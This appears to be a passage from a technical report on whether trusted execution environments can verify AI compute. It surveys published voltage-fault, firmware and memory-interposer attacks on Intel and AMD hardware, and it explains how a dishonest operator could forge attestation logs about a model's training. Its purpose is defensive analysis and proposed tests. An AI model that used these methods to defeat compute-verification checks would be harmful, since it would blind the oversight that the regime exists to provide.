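Intel responded to Plundervolt with two updates. The first, to the start-up firmware, switched off the voltage interface. The second, to the processor's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions), made SGX attestation reflect whether the interface was off. If the interface is still on, the verifier gets a message that the machine needs reconfiguring. The processor also derives different attestation keys depending on whether the interface was off at start-up.

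This kind of fix suits the verification of AI compute, because the verifier can reject reports from a prover that has not installed it.

Murdock and colleagues had recommended disabling the interface, but warned that this might not fix the root cause. Other power-management features might allow similar attacks. They also noticed that the connection between the processor and the voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard, seemed to have no authentication. The VoltPillager attack later exploited this through wires attached to the connection, and *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) notes that it worked on machines with Intel's fix.

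*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) then described another software-only attack. Server motherboards usually have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the machine remotely even when the main processor is off. On the widely used Supermicro board tested in the paper, this controller could send commands to the voltage regulator, and an attacker with root access to the host could make it do so without knowing its password. The controller also accepted altered firmware, because Supermicro had not signed its updates properly.

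An automated set-up repeated the RSA attack on an SGX enclave, running 253 tests in 545 minutes. Errors occurred in 194 tests, and in 66 of them (26% of all tests) the faulty result revealed the private key. On average, a useful fault occurred within nine minutes. In a separate experiment, raising the voltage instead permanently destroyed two processors. This is a serious threat to a cloud company, though a prover would gain little from destroying its own machines.

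Intel's fix did not stop PMFault because the attack did not use the interface Intel had disabled. SGX attestation did not reveal the attack either, because it covers neither the motherboard's wiring nor the management controller's firmware, which is stored in its own memory chip. A verifier could have received a valid report that the processor was up to date while the host was changing the voltage by another path.

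Not every board had this weakness. Supermicro's next generation of boards had properly signed firmware and a filter on commands to the regulator, and Chen and Oswald believe that the model they tested resists the attack. Two other boards of the older generation crashed when Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage, which suggests that those boards were vulnerable too. On a board from another manufacturer, ASRock, they could cut the processor's power but could not control the voltage precisely. Intel said that its server boards were not vulnerable but did not comment on the consequences for SGX.

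Better boards only partly solve the problem in AI verification, because the prover chooses them. It could buy or commission a board that lets host software reach the voltage regulator, and the attestation report would look the same. AI servers also contain many plug-in cards. On the board that Chen and Oswald studied, the owner could change a setting to connect a card to the regulator's wires, and a card with compromised firmware could then have sent the same commands.

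### What a fault could do to the declaration about model M

The experiments on Intel processors attacked SGX enclaves, but the program that wrote the log entry about model M ran in a CVM. If the same attacks worked against a CVM, forcing a wrong branch would do a different kind of damage from stealing a key.

Suppose the program continues only if the hash of the weights it has loaded matches the hash of M. The prover loads a different model and disturbs the comparison, so the program continues as if it had loaded M. The log entry is now false, but the attestation report is genuine and passes all the verifier's routine checks.

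Disturbing the calculation of the hash would be much less useful to the prover, because an error would produce some other value, with a negligible chance of matching the hash of M. It would therefore help if the program logged the hash it calculated and left the comparison to the verifier, because the prover would then have no comparison inside the TEE to corrupt. The prover might still interfere later, for example by making the program read its weights from the wrong place after hashing the right ones, much as the enclave in Plundervolt read the wrong list.

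Stealing a key would do more lasting damage than forcing a wrong branch, because the theft has to succeed only once, while the branch attack has to succeed every time the program makes the comparison. A busy server might use one attestation report to vouch for a signing key and then sign thousands of log entries with that key, to avoid requesting a new report each time. A prover that extracted the key could sign entries that report work that never happened or misdescribe work done on another machine.

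None of these experiments stole the attestation key, which would be the worst outcome. Murdock and colleagues caused errors in the SGX instructions that derive keys and authenticate reports between enclaves on one machine. By themselves, such errors only make attestation fail, but the researchers thought the errors might also leak information about the processor's long-term secrets. Because of the risk, Chen and Oswald recommended extra protection for the quoting enclave, the Intel enclave that signs attestation reports.

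Recomputing a sample of the log would still give the verifier some protection in all these cases.

### Practical limits on the attack

Voltage faults are hard to time precisely. Murdock and colleagues measured a delay of 500,000 to a million clock ticks between a request for lower voltage and the actual drop, and the delay varied from one attempt to the next. A round of AES takes about four ticks on the same kind of processor. The attacker therefore can't target a single instruction and has to repeat the operation until a useful error occurs.

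The attacker also has to tune the attack to the individual chip. Two processors with the same model number can tolerate quite different reductions in voltage, and a warm processor fails sooner than a cool one. Kenjar and colleagues found differences even between the cores of a single chip. They also found that the usable range was narrow, with exploitable errors appearing only about one step of the voltage regulator above the point where the machine became unstable.

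These limits matter most to an attacker who has broken into someone else's server, where repeated crashes could attract attention, but a prover can crash its own machine as often as it likes. It can run a script overnight to find the right conditions for each chip, and the verifier will see only the successful attempts. In a data centre with thousands of chips, a few unexplained restarts would hardly stand out.

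The need for tuning could still make large-scale cheating laborious. To corrupt the comparison on every server, the prover would have to learn how each processor behaves and keep the attack working as temperatures changed. Stealing a key avoids most of this effort, since the prover can choose the one machine whose faults are easiest to exploit. Designers therefore have a good reason to avoid using one key to attest many servers.

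A CVM may be harder to attack than an enclave because it contains a whole operating system, so a stray error has more ways to crash something before the attacker benefits. This is only a plausible guess so far, and crashes may not deter a prover that can restart the CVM at will.

### Preventing or catching the errors

Hardware could prevent this by refusing unsafe voltages, but a safe limit is hard to set because it depends on the frequency, the temperature and the individual chip, and changes as the chip ages. Tang and colleagues add that manufacturers usually learn a chip's limits only by testing it after production, but designers would have to build in the enforcement much earlier. The same model of regulator also serves many different processors, so a single limit would not suit all of them.

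The processor could also restore the normal voltage whenever it enters an enclave, but Murdock and colleagues point out that another core could lower it again a moment later. The processor would have to keep checking the voltage while any enclave was running, and waiting for the slow voltage regulator at every entry and exit would add considerable delay.

Chen and Oswald argue that the lasting solution has to be inside the processor package. The processor could monitor the voltage it actually receives, however an attacker changed it. Intel had introduced such monitoring for critical parts of its systems, and they cite a 2022 white paper on it by Daniel Nemiroff and Carlos Tokunaga. Manufacturers could also move the whole voltage regulator into the package. Either approach would be more useful to a verifier than a safer motherboard, because attestation already covers the processor and the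 verifier would not need to know how the prover wired the rest of the machine.

A processor could also do protected calculations twice and stop if the answers differ. Murdock and colleagues suggest using two cores or, with less overhead, two threads on the same core. However, two threads on the same core might agree on the same wrong answer. When Murdock and colleagues disturbed one of the SGX key instructions, it produced the same wrong key most of the time, even after a restart. Kenjar and colleagues found that the pattern of errors was stable on a given core but differed from core to core, which is a reason to use two cores.

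Software can catch some errors without new hardware. In the RSA example, the program could cube its signature before releasing it. The faulty signature gives 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55. The correct remainder is 2, so the program would withhold the signature from the attacker. This check takes little computation, and some cryptographic libraries already make it. Checking AES by decrypting each result would double the running time. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024), a survey, also cites Minefield, a more general software-only protection for SGX enclaves.

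General protection is difficult because a fault in almost any calculation can matter. Even a very small enclave built with Intel's development kit contained 23 multiplications in its supporting code, and one built with Microsoft's kit contained 203. Murdock and colleagues list machine learning among the uses where checking every multiplication would add too much overhead. A sensible compromise for AI verification would be to protect the few steps that hash the model, write the log entry and sign it, and to rely on recomputation to check the model's own arithmetic.

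### Newer TEEs and what would settle the question

A search of one preprint archive in late 2026 found no demonstration of a software voltage fault against Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the search didn't cover news reports or vendors' security notices. The work on Intel's processors doesn't show whether software can cause such faults on AMD's, since V0LTpwn did not test any AMD chips. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes a voltage attack on AMD's security processor, but that attack required physical access.

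Nothing in principle makes a CVM immune, because the timing condition applies to any digital circuit, whatever kind of TEE it is running. If host software can still access the voltage regulator, and the processor neither limits nor detects the voltage change, a CVM could miscalculate just as an enclave did. If the processor detects the change and halts, the attack achieves no more than a power cut would. Software can also inject faults without changing the voltage. The 2024 survey cites CacheWarp, which does so through the "selective state reset" named in its paper's title.

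An independent test on current hardware could largely settle this question. A team with full control of the host software and the management controller would try to make a CVM produce a wrong result without triggering an alarm. It would need to test TDX and SEV-SNP on boards from several manufacturers, including one board whose owner had deliberately left the voltage regulator accessible. Vendors could help by stating which parts of the processor their voltage monitors cover and by including the monitors' status in the attestation report.

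If a determined team failed on all of these machines, a verifier could set software voltage faults aside and concentrate on attacks that need physical access. If the team obtained only occasional wrong results, commercial TEEs could still be useful alongside recomputation while the vendors prepared a fix. If the team extracted an attestation key, a verifier would have to reject reports from every affected processor until the vendor had replaced the keys and could prove remotely that the attack no longer worked.

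## Can host software forge the attestation report?

The voltage attacks caused errors in protected programs but left their attestation reports genuine. Researchers have also forged reports using software alone, either by stealing the secrets behind the attestation key or by making a chip's security processor sign a false measurement. A patch can prevent the false signing, but it can't always stop an attacker from using secrets that were already stolen.

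### How AMD ties the key to the firmware version

SEV-SNP's attestation key changes with each security update, so that someone who breaks old firmware should not be able to sign as the new firmware. The keys for all versions come from a root seed, a 256-bit secret that differs from chip to chip and is stored in fuses, tiny links that software can blow but never restore. Each time the machine starts, permanent boot code in the security processor reads the seed, hashes it repeatedly, and passes the result to the firmware. The older the firmware, the more times the boot code applies the hash.

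Suppose AMD had planned for only four firmware versions. The boot code would calculate

s4 = root seed, s3 = H(s4), s2 = H(s3), s1 = H(s2)

and would give version 2, for example, only s2, from which that version's attestation key follows. As a stand-in for a real hash function, take the rule "square the number and keep the remainder after division by 77", with a root seed of 5. Then s3 is 25, s2 is 9 and s1 is 4. An attacker who controls version 2 has the 9 and can work out the 4 that belongs to version 1. To sign as version 3, the attacker would have to work backwards and find the right number whose square leaves 9. With numbers below 77, trying them all is easy. With 256-bit numbers and a proper hash function, it is hopeless.

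If researchers find a flaw in version 2, AMD can release version 3, and verifiers can stop accepting the keys of versions 1 and 2. New firmware can still derive the older keys, which AMD allows so that an updated machine can also attest to an earlier version.

On real chips the version numbers run from 0 to 255, and the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have their own chain. Each chain starts from the result of the previous one, so a security update to any of the three changes the final key.

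All of this depends on the root seed staying secret. In the example, someone who learned that s4 is 5 could calculate every other value. Someone who learned a real seed could do the same for every firmware version, including those AMD hasn't released yet. Only the boot code should read the seed, and after using it, the boot code blocks all reading of the fuses that store it until the machine loses power. AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with their own key, but the chip's key protects its delivery, so their key is no safer than the seed.

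### Extracting the root seed on EPYC Milan

In May 2026 Muyan Shen and Yu Qin showed that software can obtain the seed. Their paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describes an attack on an EPYC 7413, a server processor from AMD's Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. They assumed an attacker who controls the host software and can rewrite the motherboard's flash memory, which holds the firmware. An administrator can rewrite that memory remotely.

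The first half of the attack, MilanLaunchy, takes over the security processor. Milan's boot code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result. An attacker who interferes with the decryption can make the security processor run code that AMD never signed. AMD disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details. It then stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number, but it couldn't fix the boot code, which is built into the chip. Milan also loads old bootloaders, so whoever controls the host can still reinstall the vulnerable firmware.

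Up to this point the chain of hashes worked as AMD intended. Because the attacker had broken in through the oldest firmware, the boot code released only the value for the lowest version number, which can't be used to sign as a patched machine.

The second half, BadFuse, bypassed the chain. The chip prevented software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but code on the security processor could still write to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to work out the seed from write access alone. They could then sign reports for any firmware version. Earlier researchers had extracted the seed only with physical access to the machine.

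AMD learned of MilanLaunchy on 6 January 2026 and of BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April it replied that its internal expert saw no need for action on BadFuse, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin of 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and adds that it does not work on later firmware.

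That reply may satisfy a customer whose cloud company keeps its firmware up to date and guards the flash memory, but it doesn't help against a prover that owns the machine. The prover can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed, and put the current firmware back. After that, any report from that chip could be forged, even one with the latest version number. Each chip has its own seed, so the prover would have to repeat the attack on every machine whose reports it wanted to forge, but software attacks are usually easy to automate.

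AMD's newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first half of the attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated the weakness in the fuses only on Milan, so their experiments don't show whether newer chips share it. If they do, an attacker would need only some other way to run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for one such flaw in every generation from Milan to Zen 5, although AMD considers that flaw outside its threat model. On Milan, the fix left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier has to check a separate status bit.

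### Fabricked and the unlocked memory routing

A verifier would not rule out forged reports by refusing Milan processors. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, forged reports on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, again without physical access.

An interconnect called Infinity Fabric joins the pieces of silicon in an AMD server processor and carries each memory request to main memory or to a device such as a network card. Some of the routing depends on the motherboard's components, so the motherboard's start-up firmware configures it. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted because the cloud company may control it. When the firmware has finished, it should send the security processor a request to lock the routing settings, but the security processor never checked that this had happened.

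Malicious firmware can therefore leave the settings unlocked. The hypervisor then changes them just before the security processor sets up the table of page owners. As a result, the interconnect sends the security processor's entries to an address where nothing receives them. The set-up appears to succeed, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there.

A second flaw lay behind the first. When an ordinary processor core writes to main memory, the interconnect ignores the routing rules for devices, but for requests from the security processor, it applied those rules first. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't tell whether AMD had intended this.

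With control of the table, the researchers replaced the measurement of an altered CVM with that of an approved one, and the security processor signed the false value every time. In a second experiment, they waited until a CVM had passed attestation and then switched on its debugging mode, which lets the hypervisor ask the security processor to decrypt the CVM's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the CVM couldn't detect failed attempts. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds.

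In the model M example, the prover could start a CVM whose logging program it had changed to write false logs. The report would still show the approved program's measurement, and the verifier would find nothing wrong with the signature, nonce or certificates.

However, the attestation key never left the chip and the firmware version in the report was still real, so once AMD fixed the firmware, a verifier could rule out the attack by requiring the new version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum version for each product. AMD released the fix for Zen 5 servers on 26 November 2025, for Milan on 2 December and for the Zen 4 products on 15 December. The researchers had no suitable board to test the two older generations. AMD's description of the flaw mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the fixes suggest that it affects older products too.

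AMD gave Fabricked, an attack on its Infinity Fabric, a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The scoring system gives a flaw a lower score if the attacker needs administrator rights, as Fabricked's does. The prover has those rights from the start, so scores lowered for this reason are too low for a verifier.

The same group at ETH Zurich soon found other ways to attack the security processor. In *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the hypervisor changes the addresses of devices inside the processor to make the security processor write values the attacker chose. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the security processor use outdated copies of memory. According to XCA, the group's website, this let the researchers forge the page that holds a CVM's attestation data. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) again corrupts the interconnect's routing, sending the security processor's reads and writes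 to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's start-up checks then pass even though the memory protections are not set. Mior can also produce valid attestation reports with false contents.

### Software attacks on AMD and Intel compared

Several other attacks break a CVM without forging its report. CacheWarp uses a faulty processor instruction to undo a CVM's recent changes to memory, so the program continues with old data. StackWarp moves the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its temporary data and the place to continue after a subtask. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), it can recover an RSA key from a single faulty signature, as Plundervolt did by lowering the voltage. In RMPocalypse, the ordinary cores alter parts of the memory ownership table while the security processor is still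 setting it up, as SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* explains. Fabricked corrupts the same table, so an RMPocalypse attacker could presumably forge reports in the same way.

Google's researchers found that AMD's processors did not properly check microcode signatures, so an administrator could install their own microcode. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* describes a demonstration in which the processor's random number instruction always returned 4. Programs that use these numbers to generate keys would then produce keys that an attacker can guess. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that breaks only secrecy, by reading fragments of a CVM's data left in the processor's cache.

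Intel's TEEs have a longer record of attacks. Foreshadow (Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) read data from SGX enclaves, including the attestation key, by exploiting work that the processor does ahead of time and then discards. With that key, the researchers could forge reports. Intel issued updates and new keys, but in 2020 SGAxe (van Schaik and colleagues) extracted attestation keys again, from machines that Intel regarded as up to date. On TDX, TDXdown (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) tracked a CVM's execution closely enough to recover signing keys from the software inside it.

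| Attack | What the attacker needs | Which guarantee fails | Does an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (AMD) | Control of the host and its firmware flash | Attestation | No, once the attacker has the seed |
| Fabricked (AMD) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Yes |
| Mior (AMD) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Yes, though part of the fix came after publication |
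| RMPocalypse (AMD) | Administrator rights on the host | Integrity | Yes |
| CacheWarp (AMD) | Control of the hypervisor | Integrity | Yes |
| StackWarp (AMD) | Control of the hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Integrity, which can then expose secrets | Yes |
| Microcode-signature flaw (AMD) | Administrator rights on the host | Secrecy and integrity | Yes, with a further update for attestation |
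| Skyfall (AMD) | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy | Yes, through microcode |
| Foreshadow and SGAxe (Intel SGX) | Control of the host | Secrecy, then attestation through the stolen key | Yes, with new keys |
| TDXdown (Intel TDX) | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy | Partly; Intel left one technique to software developers |

Most of the table concerns AMD, but this doesn't show that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both companies' interconnects but gave up on Intel's because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD had published documentation and some of its source code. They mention a Google review that found no weakness in how TDX handles malicious start-up firmware, but the reviewers also complained that missing specifications and source code made TDX hard to evaluate.

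A host can also mislead the verifier without altering the report. The host gives a CVM certain tables that describe the machine's hardware, and the launch measurement does not cover them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* cites work by Takekoshi and colleagues, who used these tables to run their own code in the CVM's operating system. The measurement is correct but incomplete, and the fix belongs in the software inside the CVM.

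### What patches, new keys and revocation repair

Nearly every attack in the table has a fix, and defenders of commercial TEEs can fairly say that security normally improves this way. AMD released its main server fixes for Fabricked four months before the details became public on 14 April 2026, so an operator that updated promptly was safe from anyone who learned of the attack from the paper.

This timetable protects customers against outsiders, but it may favour a dishonest prover. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do because they install the patches, yet the providers may themselves be the attackers. Large AI companies run these clouds or rent from them. Between late November and mid-April, a skilled operator could have compared the old and new firmware to find out what AMD had changed, while verifiers had no public reason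 to demand the new version. AMD published the bulletin that told verifiers what to reject 254 days after the researchers reported the flaw on 3 August 2025. A prover that had found the flaw independently could have used it for even longer.

The fix for the microcode flaw Google reported took less time. AMD received the report on 25 September 2024, fixed the flaw on 17 December, and the public learned of it on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). The first list of affected processors stopped at Zen 4. Tom's Hardware later reported in *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* that AMD had added Zen 5. In the meantime, a careful verifier could have updated its rules for the older processors and continued to trust Zen 5.

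Patches can also arrive in pieces. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reported in November 2026 that AMD had dated its SEV firmware for Mior and its microcode for Skyfall 12 August. AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, the article said. A verifier that required the complete fix for Mior would have had to reject all operators, honest or dishonest, for some weeks.

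Leniency toward unpatched machines has exposed secrets before. In *SoK: SGX.Fail* (2022), van Schaik, Seto and colleagues surveyed known attacks on SGX and how products that relied on it coped. One such product was Secret Network, a blockchain that kept transactions private by processing them in enclaves, with one master secret shared by all its nodes. Intel disclosed a serious SGX flaw in August 2022, but its attestation service still accepted unpatched machines that autumn because Intel gives manufacturers and customers time to install updates. The researchers joined the network with a vulnerable machine and extracted the master secret, which could decrypt private transactions going back to the network's launch.

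Secret Network's later updates could protect new transactions but not old ones, and a verifier of AI compute has a similar problem with old reports. Suppose a prover logged a training run on Zen 5 servers from September 2025 to January 2026 and installed AMD's fix in December. The verifier can tell from the new version number that Fabricked could not have forged the January reports. It has no such assurance about the reports from September to November, even though they showed the latest version available when the chips signed them. The verifier would have to check those entries another way, such as by recomputing a sample of the work, which would be possible only if the prover had kept the weights and data.

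Whether a firmware update stops the forgeries depends on what the attacker took. If the attacker only tricked the security processor, fixing the firmware is enough. If the attacker extracted the key for one firmware version, a new version brings a new key, and the old key is useless once verifiers reject it. But an attacker who has the root seed can still forge reports after any update, because the new keys are also derived from that seed, and AMD can't replace it in the fuses. The bulletin on Fabricked specifies which firmware version verifiers should require on Milan, but a prover with a Milan chip's seed can sign a report that lists that version.

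Revoking a chip's certificate could stop the use of a stolen seed, but only if someone knew which chip the seed came from. AMD could instead revoke the certificates of all Milan chips, but this would be unfair to honest owners, and AMD gave no sign in its response to BadFuse that it plans to. A verifier can refuse attestation from Milan chips without waiting for AMD, and treat their work as unverified. The main cost to the prover would be buying new host processors.

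Future chips could avoid this particular failure. Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the seed's fuses and enabling an error check that Milan's designers included but left disabled. AMD could also derive keys from the firmware's content, not just its version number, so that altered firmware would produce the wrong key. An updated machine could then no longer attest to an older version, and AMD could not issue several releases under one version number.

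Mathematical proof can rule out some mistakes in advance. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) modelled the commands that CVMs and hypervisors use to communicate with the security processor. They tested nearly a hundred properties, most of which held. One weakness was in migration, which moves a running CVM to another machine under the control of a helper CVM. A cloud company might exploit it to convince a third party that a CVM was running on updated firmware when it wasn't. The researchers couldn't test this on real hardware, and a verifier can avoid the risk by rejecting CVMs that have such a helper, since the attestation report shows whether one exists. But the model left out memory encryption and the table of page owners, and Fabricked, RMPocalypse and Mior all attack that table or its set-up. A proof that also covered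 the routing of memory requests would be much more valuable, but much harder to produce.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least eight software attacks on SEV-SNP. The pace is partly due to the attention AMD's openness has attracted. Each fix removes a real flaw, but Mior exploited the same interconnect as Fabricked after AMD had fixed the earlier attack, so a verifier should plan for further flaws.

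### What would settle the question

Host software has already forged attestation reports on both AMD's and Intel's hardware. It is still unclear whether vendors can keep each forgery temporary, and examining the root seed is the best way to find out. AMD could begin by stating whether software can write to the seed's fuses on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips. It could then simulate a new firmware flaw by letting an independent team run its own code on the security processor of a current chip and try to obtain the seed.

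If the team succeeded, any future flaw that gave an attacker control of the security processor could permanently destroy trust in that chip. Verifiers could then use reports from machines in the prover's hands only as supporting evidence. If the team failed after a serious attempt, the commercial approach would depend mostly on how fast verifiers and operators react to new flaws. A regulator could measure this in a drill by choosing a real security update, setting a deadline, and recording how long it takes for every monitored machine to either install the update or lose its trusted status. Vendors would also have to tell verifiers about new flaws no later than they tell the companies under inspection.

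The short list of published attacks on TDX is weak evidence that host software can't forge a TDX report. For it to be stronger evidence, Intel would have to allow a similar test of the secrets behind its own attestation keys and give outside reviewers the specifications for its interconnect checks.

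## Does physical possession of the machine defeat it?

Vendors have fixed most of the flaws that let host software forge attestation reports. But a prover that owns the machine can also open the case and attach a device to the wires between the chips. Researchers have extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs this way, using equipment that cost about $30 to $1,000. Both companies respond that they do not claim their TEEs can withstand such attacks.

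### What the vendors exclude

After researchers published two attacks on SGX in 2025, Intel said that the memory encryption in its server processors gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access. The encryption does not stop that person from altering the encrypted data or replacing it with an old copy. Intel had published these limits in 2021, so it saw no new flaw and did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

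AMD's bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (28 October 2025) confirms that researchers read secrets from a running machine, but says AMD plans no mitigation because it, too, considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP.

These exclusions also affect NVIDIA's GPUs, whatever NVIDIA promises about the GPU itself. The H100's confidential computing mode works with a CVM on an Intel or AMD processor, so an owner who can forge the CVM's report may not need to attack the GPU.

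Companies have often described these protections more generously to customers. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) notes that Microsoft Azure described SGX as a safeguard against malicious insiders, and that the software company Fortanix told customers they could run applications on infrastructure they did not trust. AMD once wrote that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not access the data in a protected virtual machine. That may be true of an administrator who works only through software, but a reader could easily take the claim to cover one with physical access to the machine.

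According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP customers need not trust technicians who handle machines that are switched off, but must trust whoever hosts the running hardware. This boundary is awkward in practice, because a technician can fit a device to a server while it is off and leave it there. Asad and colleagues also argue that the recent physical attacks confirm vendors were right to exclude such attacks from the threat model, because defending against them takes a different and much more expensive kind of protection, which the host usually provides. In AI verification, the host is the party being checked, so a verifier can't simply rely on it for that protection.

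A verifier can respond to a firmware flaw by refusing reports from the old version, but when a vendor excludes an attack and doesn't intend to fix it, there is no new version to require. Sardar (2026) noted in July that two of the three memory attacks of 2025 still had no CVE, so a verifier that relied on the CVE catalogue would not find them.

### Changing the voltage from outside

VoltPillager gets around Intel's fix for Plundervolt with a device that costs about $30 to build and sends its own commands to the voltage regulator over two wires. The attacker needs control of the host software and access to the motherboard, but doesn't have to open the chip.

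Chen and colleagues used three machines with Intel desktop and laptop processors, having damaged a fourth by short-circuiting it. They recovered secret keys from SGX enclaves, including one running Microsoft's unmodified sample program for encrypting files. They also found a kind of error that the software attacks had not revealed, in which the processor briefly delays writing a value to memory and the program continues with the old one. Sending the commands directly also gave them better control over timing, and poor control had seriously limited the software attacks.

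The researchers reported the attack to Intel on 13 March 2020. Intel replied on 5 May that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the issue further.

In 2021, researchers at TU Berlin attacked a more valuable target, the security processor that signs AMD's attestation reports. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes how a short drop in voltage disturbed this processor while it ran its permanent boot code, which let the researchers run their own software on it. The equipment consisted of a $30 microcontroller and a $12 device for rewriting the memory chip that stores the firmware. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every generation of AMD server processor that then supported memory encryption for virtual machines. It needed some initial tuning for each processor and then ran automatically.

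With control of the security processor, the researchers could decrypt a virtual machine's memory and extract the keys that sign attestation reports. On Zen 3, they obtained the secrets used to derive the keys for every firmware version. They proved it by signing the title of their paper with the extracted keys and publishing the signatures. Anyone could check these against AMD's public keys, and a forged attestation report would have passed the same check.

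Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025) summarises an AMD bulletin of 12 August 2025 about voltage faults against protected virtual machines on an EPYC 7272, a Zen 2 processor that predates SEV-SNP. AMD again placed physical attacks outside its threat model, but added that integrity checks inside newer EPYC processors may deter voltage faults. If they do, current chips could be considerably harder to attack this way. AMD's claim is cautious, though, and a verifier would need to know which calculations the checks cover.

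### Reading and redirecting memory

Attacks on memory are generally easier to carry out than fault injection, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. They avoid the tuning and crashes that voltage faults involve. The memory modules are separate parts that plug into the motherboard, and encrypted data constantly travels between them and the processor.

Physical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) used to be expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded which memory addresses an enclave used, which the processor sends unencrypted, and inferred secrets from the pattern. Their signal analyser cost about $170,000, so people who relied on TEEs could reasonably say that such attacks required a well-funded laboratory.

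Three attacks published in 2025 made that argument hard to sustain. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, work on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of their interposers at $50 to $1,000.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to make two different addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor does not protect. Intel acknowledges that this let the researchers freely read and write SGX's protected memory. The attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP.

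An earlier attack called BadRAM created duplicate addresses with $10 of equipment, SecurityWeek reports. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicates when the machine starts and records the check in the attestation report. Battering RAM avoids detection because its interposer can behave normally during start-up and begin redirecting addresses later, so the attestation report would still correctly show that the check was completed.

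Intel says that an integrity mode in its newer server processors gives additional protection against this kind of redirection. The mode would not stop an attacker who only records data on its way to and from memory. WireTap, a paper from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used encrypted data recorded this way to attack SGX, putting secrets at risk that included its attestation keys.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built the interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts, and the whole set-up cost less than $1,000.

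The attack works without breaking the encryption because the same data, written to the same address, always produces the same ciphertext. When a program makes an elliptic-curve signature, it generates a new secret number k, splits it into short pieces, and uses each piece to select an entry from a table in memory. Suppose each piece is two bits long, so the table has four entries. An attacker who has learned to recognise the ciphertext of each entry, and sees the program use the third, fourth and second entries in that order, knows that k is 10 11 01 in binary.

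Knowing k is enough to find the signing key d, because the two are linked by the equation

s × k = z + r × d

in which all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed public number. Here r and s are the two halves of the signature and z comes from the message, so k and d are the only unknowns. A program must therefore keep k as secret as the key itself. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to extract a key from Intel's attestation system.

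Chuang and colleagues extracted the key of the Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. They used it to certify their own signing keys, with which they could sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's attestation system rated it as up to date.

AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which blocks attackers who try to read it through software. Hiding the memory this way does not stop an interposer, which reads the data after it leaves the processor. On a Zen 5 machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). They did not extract AMD's attestation key, so the result is less severe for AMD than for Intel.

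The interposer monitors only one of the machine's memory channels, and Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with sixteen channels, to run SGX or TDX. The attacker therefore has to control the operating system closely enough to make the secret data appear on that channel at the right moment. A thief in someone else's data centre would struggle to do this, but a prover already controls the software.

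| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | What it obtained | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoltPillager (Intel SGX) | About $30 | Wires on the motherboard | Keys inside enclaves | Out of scope |
| TU Berlin attack (AMD, Zen 1 to Zen 3) | About $42 | Motherboard and firmware chip | Attestation keys | Voltage faults are out of scope |
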